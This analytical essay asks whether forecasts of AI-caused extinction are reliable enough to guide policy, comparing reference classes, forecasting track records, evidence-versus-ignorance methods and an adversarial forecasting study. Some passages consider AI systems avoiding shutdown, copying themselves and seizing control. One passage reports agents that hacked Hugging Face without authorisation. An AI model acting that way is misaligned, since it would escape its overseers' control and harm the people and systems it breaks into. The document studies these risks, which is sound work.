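Scoring rules give forecasters no reward for correctly predicting extinction, and some critics think governments should ignore such forecasts altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this. They don't object to researchers or companies using the numbers. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to justify the burden on those companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch is enough.

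Some critics argue that a forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or a good track record, and that none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different set of past drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. No country had left the eurozone when forecasters considered a Greek exit in 2015, but Tetlock points out that they could compare it with failed negotiations or with states leaving other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is much less like anything in the historical record. In their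 view, we can't learn anything from extinct species or past industrial revolutions about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that many serious risks, including nuclear escalation, lack a clear reference class, and that forecasts of them can still be informative. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus forecasters put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. But anyone forecasting extinction has much less evidence than those forecasters, who could watch troops gather at the border and knew that Russia had attacked its neighbours before.

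### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff explored what a wide range of reference classes would imply. The table gives his average base rates for human extinction in the first ten and first fifty years after superhuman AGI arrives.

| Reference class | What he measures | First 10 years | Range for 10 years | First 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
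| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.001% | 0–0.01% | 0.005% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 1.6% | 0–16.5% | 6.7% |
| Today's AI systems | Extrapolated chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.014% | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |
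| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it | 3.6% | 0.5–5.9% | 3.9% |

He also looked at governments and corporations, which are in some ways more capable than any individual, but only to estimate how much of the world's resources AGI might control. That class gave an average of 20%.

Some of these reference classes are very weak evidence. AI systems have killed so few people that no statistical curve fits the data, and Freitas-Groff calls the extrapolation to eight billion deaths very tenuous. Car recalls are also very different from human extinction. He gives most weight to the arrival of new species, followed by known extinction threats. His overall average estimate for the ten-year risk is 1%, but the geometric mean of the same estimates is 0.007%.

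The figure for earlier inventions shows how much depends on counting. He starts with a standard statistical assumption for cases where little is known, and updates it on $n$ threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction. The chance that the next one does is then

$$\frac{1}{2n+2}$$

Grouping inventions into ten broad categories gives a 4.5% probability of extinction, while counting about 90 inventions separately gives 0.5%. The lack of past human extinctions is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone alive to count them would find none.

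His species class allows an even wider choice. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out after humans spread across the world. If AGI is to humans as humans were to those animals, the base rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff also considers all great apes as examples of an intelligent newcomer. There are eight species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average is

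$$\frac{50\%}{8} = 6.25\%$$

For all 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%.

Those extinctions took thousands of years, so a ten-year estimate also requires an assumption about speed. If AGI spreads no faster than a biological species, the risk in ten years is about zero. As an alternative, Freitas-Groff measures time by the amount of computation. He estimates a 24.7% chance that, within ten years of AGI, computers will have added as much computation as human brains had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions, and he multiplies each base rate by that probability.

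| AGI compared with | Eventual base rate | First 10 years, measured by computation | First 10 years, at a biological pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 12% | About 0 |
| An average great ape | 6.25% | 1.5% | About 0 |
| An average primate | 0.11% | 0.03% | About 0 |

The same fact about mammoths therefore gives a ten-year risk of about zero to 12%. Caplan and Hanson's disagreement also depended heavily on whose years to count.

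People worry about AGI because it would have more of what sets humans apart from gorillas, so the primate average seems the least suitable. Humans differ from typical victims because they live almost everywhere, can see the danger coming, and will design AGI themselves. Large animals also suffered unusually heavy losses. If Freitas-Groff uses all mammals and their projected losses over the next century, the rate for humans falls from 50% to 16%. On the other hand, 62–80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. This suggests that a sudden arrival of AGI would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

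Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", with estimates of AGI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from one in 10,000 to one in six. That largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But only the comparison with megafauna gives a probability of extinction near or above 50%, so someone who is almost certain of extinction must be relying on an argument about how AI works.

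### A theory of how it would happen

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids even though no human has seen a very large one hit the Earth. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can extend the relationship between size and frequency to larger ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. Researchers have tried to predict when AGI will arrive by estimating how much computation the human brain performs, but that estimate can't be used to predict whether people would lose control of it. Carlsmith's chain of premises has the form of a deduction, but he had to use his own judgement to assign every probability.

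Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, written before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, defends such judgements. He argues that people always need informal reasoning to decide which model to use and how far to trust it. When they have less theory to go on, they should treat their probabilities as more tentative, but he sees no point at which they should stop giving them. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that probabilities for unique events make sense in principle, but they object that the estimates of extinction risk have too little support.

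Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should give a probability of 50%. The answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. Doom gets a half if the only outcomes are doom and no doom, but if we divide them into, say, extinction, disempowerment and neither, each gets a third. Alexander adds that nobody is really that ignorant, since everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world.

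Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that their model is wrong, and no model can supply that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the final number will always be a guess. This is true, but it affects low estimates at least as much as high ones. Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction at 0.01%, there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total is

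$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 0.5\%$$

or about fifty times what the model gave. With a model that gives 99%, the same doubts lower the total to about 90%. Doubt about models tends to pull extreme estimates towards the middle, so it is a reason to distrust LeCun's confidence as well as Yampolskiy's.

### A good track record

Forecasters who can't explain a number might still ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts were accurate. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 20% of the things a forecaster calls 20% likely happen, and likewise for other percentages. Alexander says the forecasting group Samotsvety passes this test, and cites research suggesting that the difference is meaningful when a superforecaster says 23% instead of 20%.

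Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. Humanity will go through the first ten years of a machine-dominated economy at most once, so nobody can build a record on that question. We have to rely on forecasters' records on other questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at those carries over to this one. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

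Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, the other is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing this in the forecasters' Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it would take about a hundred million.

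These numbers are so large partly because rare events make up only a hundredth of the questions in their example, and partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is good evidence that the forecasts are too high, because correct forecasts would have only a 5% chance of that result. Such a test can therefore detect this habit, but a good result would show skill only at the kinds of rare event tested.

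Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about the risk are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens, so unsure forecasters have a motive to give higher estimates. But that penalty could not be applied to a forecast of extinction, because no one would be left to apply it.

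Hickman suggests judging people by how well they forecast AI progress over the next few years, since someone who is surprised by each new system may not be the best person to ask whether AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a track record is meaningful for predicting further milestones. But it hasn't yet helped to choose between estimates of extinction, because people who did well on the tournament's resolved questions saw about as much existential risk as those who did badly.

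### Deciding without a number

If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, nobody can be confident that it is low, as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know that if the probabilities were so unreliable. They wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

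Every decision about a precaution also depends on a view of the risk, whether or not anyone states it. Let $p$ be the probability of extinction, $r$ the share of that risk the precaution removes, $L$ the loss from extinction and $C$ the cost of the precaution. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the precaution is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,L > C$$

Suppose a precaution would reduce the probability of extinction from $p$ to $0.9p$, and would cost a thousandth of the value that extinction would destroy. The precaution is worthwhile if $p$ is above 1%. A government that rejects it because the danger is too remote is acting as if $p$ were below 1%, even if no official has written down a number.

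Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this kind of reasoning because, if $L$ includes everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that even a tiny $p$ would justify almost any sacrifice. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

The share $r$ can be as hard to estimate as $p$. Another reader of the essay pointed out that we can estimate the risk from an asteroid if people do nothing, then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, as Christiano also found when he tried to define a world without safety work.

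Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of justifying probabilities falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, not on those who want to leave people alone. This principle is reasonable for most laws but less convincing here, because a company that builds dangerous AI also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Alexander accepts that a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone should give a 50% probability of heads for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin if they don't know which way it is biased. He says we can ask how much evidence there is if we want to know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes always asking and gives several ways to express the answer.

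He illustrates them with a six-sided die. We have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the other three.

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. We know of one star on six sides, so our Belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after we subtract the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
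- A **confidence triplet** lists the evidence for an outcome, the evidence against it, and ignorance, which together add up to one. For the star, it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A single probability doesn't show how much we don't know. If we have seen three sides of a six-sided die and one has a star, we might say the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, but we would say the same if we had seen all six sides and two had stars.

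The table shows three ways to express Christiano's estimate of a 20% chance that most people die in the first ten years as a triplet. The third uses another of Lohn's tools, in which an analyst treats the expert as only partly reliable and assigns the remaining weight to ignorance. The 30% reliability comes from Lohn's example and isn't a judgment of Christiano's reliability.

| Reading of the 20% | Most die | Most survive | Ignorance | Belief in survival | Plausibility of survival |
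|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is complete | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| There is some evidence of death and the rest is unknown | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% | 80% |
| Complete evidence from an expert who is 30% reliable | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.7 | 24% | 94% |

Given Christiano's caveats, the last row is probably closer to what he meant than the first. On that reading, survival is entirely plausible, but we have little firm evidence for it.

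Lohn converts a triplet back into a probability by dividing the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it. This gives a 20% chance of mass death in the first and last rows, as it should. In the middle row it gives 100%, because the little evidence available all supports that outcome. The conversion is therefore unreliable when ignorance is large and the evidence is one-sided.

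Lohn also explains how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%, and both think their evidence is complete. Multiplying their probabilities gives a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the risk is 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief in catastrophe of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

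Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If two experts have separate reasons to expect safety, their combined confidence in it should be higher than either's alone, which is why Dempster's rule gives less than 15%. But AI forecasters have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging based on multiplication, which here gives about 17%. An analyst who chose the wrong rule could therefore report a quarter of the risk that either expert estimates.

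Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". People have also had less practice with them than with probabilities. He mainly wants clearer communication, so he advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. A government told that survival has a Belief of 24% and a Plausibility of 94% would still have to judge how much to spend on precautions.

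### Subjective, uncalibrated or useless

According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that people who give probabilities like his own 10–20% are "just giving you their gut feeling". LeCun, who disagrees with Hinton about almost everything else in this debate, also calls any such figure a wild guess. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100 at 20%, but stresses that people should treat such numbers as very tentative.

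Everyone who gives these numbers admits that they are subjective. Subjective numbers can still be well calibrated, since Samotsvety's forecasts are subjective too and have a good record. They can also be useful.

We don't know whether estimates of extinction risk are calibrated, because nobody can test them directly. But there is indirect evidence against many of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. The two groups had read each other's arguments for months, so at least one was probably far from the best estimate the evidence allowed. The lightning experiment is more worrying, because it showed how much people's answers can depend on how researchers ask the question.

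Whether the estimates are useful depends on the decision. If a precaution is worthwhile only above a 1% risk, they help little, because informed people give estimates both above and below 1%. But if another precaution removed as much of the risk at a hundredth of the cost, it would be worthwhile above 0.01%, and even a very rough estimate could be enough to decide.

Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal mistakes that words would hide. Hickman describes a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman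 calls the change tenfold, so she probably meant one in 100,000 rather than one in a thousand. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if the sceptic had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and would become "less unlikely" after an attack.

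## Why the estimates differ

Stating beliefs as numbers can reveal a contradiction in one person's views, but comparing different people's numbers is harder because most of them are estimates of different things. The last column of this table gives the chance of surviving the first years after the transition, or notes what is missing if an estimate doesn't include that chance.

| Estimate | Event | Clock starts | Window | Method | Figure | Survival in the first years |
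|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, on Hanson's ems | Ems take human property | Start of the em era | 1 year | Assumed risk per generation | 40% | Needs the chance that people who lose their property die |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | AI able to replace human labour | 10 years | Personal judgement | 20% | 80% that most people survive |
| Greenblatt | Everyone dies | AI takeover | 300 years | Chain of judgements | 25% | Needs the chance of takeover |
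| Carlsmith, 2021 | Permanent disempowerment | 2021 | To 2070 | Six premises | 5% | Needs the share of cases in which people die, and when |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, population collapse or loss of meaningful choice | Today | A few thousand years | Four survival stories | At least 5% | Needs the timing |
| Critch | Everyone dies after machines take over industry | 2030s | To 2050 | Personal judgement | 44% | Needs the share of deaths that come early |
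| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | September 2026 | 10 years | Personal judgement | Over 10% | Needs the date of the transition |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | December 2024 | None | Survey | Median 10% | Needs the timing and the share of deaths |
| Summit on Existential Security | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | February 2026 | To 2100 | Survey | Median 25% | Needs the timing and the share of deaths |
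| 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2022 | To 2100 | Forecasts and debate | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | Needs the date of the transition |
| Survey after the tournament | Extinction, if AGI arises by 2070 | AGI | To 2100 | Forecasts | 1% and 6% | At least 99% and 94% |
| Metaculus | Extinction | AGI | 5 years | Open forecasting site | 2% | 98% |
| Freitas-Groff | AGI causes extinction | Superhuman AGI | 10 years | Base rates | 1% | 99% |

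Only Christiano, Metaculus and Freitas-Groff forecast deaths over a period that starts at the transition and lasts no more than ten years. Their estimates are 80%, 98% and 99%. Christiano's is lower partly because it treats disasters that leave billions alive as failures, whereas the other two count only extinction.

### One person, four answers

A forecaster's estimate depends on the question she is asked. Suppose she gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, a 20% chance of an AI takeover if AGI arrives, and a 25% chance of extinction if AI takes over. She counts no other risk and expects any takeover or extinction to come before 2100. She would then put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 16%, the chance of extinction by 2100 at 4%, and the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by then at 5%.

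| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 4% |
| Will AI cause extinction if AGI arrives? | 0.2 × 0.25 | 5% |
| Will AI take over by 2100? | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
| Will AI take over if AGI arrives? | 0.2 | 20% |

A newspaper could print the 4% and the 20% as the views of an optimist and a pessimist. The largest answer is five times the smallest because

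$$\frac{1}{P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{takeover})} = \frac{1}{0.8 \times 0.25} = 5$$

The ratio is larger for people who doubt that AGI is coming or that a takeover would kill everyone. It would be 100 for someone who puts the chance of AGI at 20% and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 5%. But the tournament's forecasters all answered the same question with the same deadline, and even excluding the most extreme tenth of them, the highest estimate was nearly 400,000 times the lowest. Nearly all of that spread must come from different beliefs about the world.

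### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

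The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's view, and together they looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

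The forecasters were estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this more narrowly than philosophers do, so a comfortable life under machine control wouldn't count. Their definition covers only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

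| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, every concerned participant still gave a higher forecast than every sceptic. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

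The two groups disagree partly about whether anyone would be left alive. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's estimate is therefore about 30 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the rest, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an important claim, that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group's own summary began with that claim, as a reader noticed in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

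### Looking for a question that would settle it

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk if it didn't. The table gives some of the results, with each figure a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's beliefs.

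| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
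| Experts accept a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Governments enforce a six-month pause in AI research | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| The American economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about copying, resources and shutdown narrowed the gap between the two sides more than any other, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues call a typical pair Blake (a sceptic, at 0.2%) and Yael (concerned, at 22.9%). If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move. If they didn't, Yael's would drop to 19.4%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the gap between them would shrink from 22.7 points to a little under 22, or by about a twentieth.

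Most of that comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if the testers find nothing. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if the testers did find something, but he gives that only a 1% chance. Like Hickman's sceptic, he would contradict himself if he thought a large rise was likely, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%. Good evidence could still raise a sceptic's estimate a lot, but he must think beforehand that such evidence is unlikely to appear.

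One of the listed events may already have happened. The question about disabling a costly AI system counted hacking that nobody had ordered as "power-seeking", and in 2026 OpenAI had to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If that incident counts, the 2023 answers imply a risk of 30% for the concerned group and 0.2% for the sceptics. Both estimates would rise, but they would still differ by a factor of 150.

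The groups also differed in which evidence would change their estimates. Among possible events by 2030, the concerned group would learn most from alignment researchers becoming less worried, which wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. Participants may have assumed that whatever persuaded people whose judgement they trusted would persuade them too; they probably weren't planning to copy their colleagues.

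These conditional answers change easily. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing people in two escalating incidents, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than what they would have said if the incidents didn't happen. They also said that new government policies would do little to change their estimates, but several lowered theirs within weeks because governments had started to take notice.

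Participants also estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, a scenario close to a machine-dominated economy. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the highest sceptic estimate (11.2%) was below the lowest concerned one (15%). Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Those who expected less risk argued that it would show that people could control very powerful AI. One said that living through such a year would mean AGI had arrived and hadn't killed everyone.

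### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers extended the deadline to the year 3023 and added milder disasters. The organisers asked about AI causing extinction, halving the population, or lowering average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of these was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

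| When the first such disaster comes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) Some of this agreement comes from the milder outcomes. For a collapse in wellbeing caused by people misusing AI before 2100, the sceptics' median of 4% was higher than the concerned group's 2%. For AI deliberately killing everyone by then, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%.

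Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the sceptics' median estimate for the year by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics attributed the long delay to important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that people would build powerful AI but choose not to use it widely.

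The sceptics' 0.12% is hard to apply to a machine-dominated economy because many of them seem to have pictured a twenty-first century in which machines think better than people but people still run things. If so, their forecast to 2100 mostly covers years before the transition, and could be low even if they thought the transition itself was dangerous. They were not all relaxed about the danger, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

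### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Some people who worry about AI think sceptics just haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 AI specialists, about a tenth of the 1,090 he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field didn't ask for probabilities, so his results concern attitudes to risk, not p(doom).

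The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool think future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But the clusters overlap. In the whole sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

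Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving system off, compared with 41% of the others. Only 21% of respondents had a fair knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. Those who knew less about it were more likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

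Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. It could equally be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety than people who find the subject silly. The safety researchers in the survey, though few, could also produce part of the correlation, because they know the terms from their job and probably took the job because they were worried. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

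Field included an experiment, which can separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI), then repeated the questions. Concern rose slightly, but he found no clear effect of the readings. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

The sceptics in the Institute's debate are better evidence. They spent a median of 80 hours on the best arguments worried specialists could offer, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. People with settled views may be unusually hard to persuade, and newcomers at the Harvard talk did raise their estimates after an hour. Ignorance of the arguments could therefore explain some low answers in large surveys of AI researchers, but not the low estimates of well-read superforecasters.

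### The assumptions that matter most

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Moral views affect how bad people think extinction would be, but they shouldn't affect how likely they think it is. The other disagreements are about five assumptions, listed here in rough order of how many times larger or smaller each can make an estimate.

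Sceptics start from humanity's long record of survival and ask what would have to go wrong to end it, while concerned people start from the arrival of a more capable species and ask how humanity could survive it. In Freitas-Groff's reference classes, known extinction threats give a ten-year risk of 0.001%, while comparing AGI's arrival to that of humans, with people in the position of the mammoths, can give 12%, which is 12,000 times as high.

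People who start with very different estimates can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AI kills everyone as in one where it doesn't. The one who started at 1 in 100,000 moves to about 1 in 10,000, and the one who started at 50% moves to 91%.

Readers of the Institute's summary argued about whether this reflects a difference in worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues had found that concerned participants trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more. One reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to give a long argument, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it has happened. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade careful people with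 good track records. The rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence doesn't settle the dispute, since each side thinks the other is making the extraordinary claim.

**The speed of change** matters almost as much for survival in the first years. In the em economy, switching from human years to em years raised the yearly risk of expropriation about two-thousandfold. In the Institute's debate, the groups' estimates over a thousand years were nearly the same, but their estimates for the period before 2100 differed almost fivefold. Someone who expects harm to build up over centuries can think humanity's long-run prospects are poor but the first decade is very safe. Speed also affects the assumptions below, because a slow transition gives people time to notice and fix problems.

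**The difficulty of alignment.** Solving alignment in principle would cut the concerned group's median from 24% to 2%, a larger change than any other event in the table of cruxes would cause. The sceptics' median wouldn't change, perhaps because they already expect people to keep AI under control. Simon Fraser University sorts published estimates into four groups, ranging from those of people who think outside control is enough to those of people who think nobody can solve alignment. Carlsmith and Soares differed less, putting the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones at 40% and 95% respectively.

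The estimates differ partly because forecasters expect different human responses to the risk. By Christiano's 2023 figures, prevention efforts make takeover by human-built AI systems about a third as likely as it would otherwise be. A six-month pause would reduce the concerned group's estimate by a similar factor. Sceptics expect warnings to come early and people to act on them. This assumption is hard to separate from the question of how difficult alignment is, because even a mediocre response would be enough if alignment were easy.

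**Whether AI in control would spare people.** Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, while someone who expected certain death would put it at 100%. This difference changes estimates of extinction by a factor of four, which is small compared with the factor of thousands between the starting points. It doesn't affect estimates of takeover itself.

The order changes if we measure the effect on survival in percentage points. Raising the risk of extinction from one in a million to one in a thousand multiplies it by a thousand, but lowers the chance of survival by only a tenth of a point. For someone who is sure that AI will take over, replacing Greenblatt's estimate with certain death lowers the chance of survival by 75 points.
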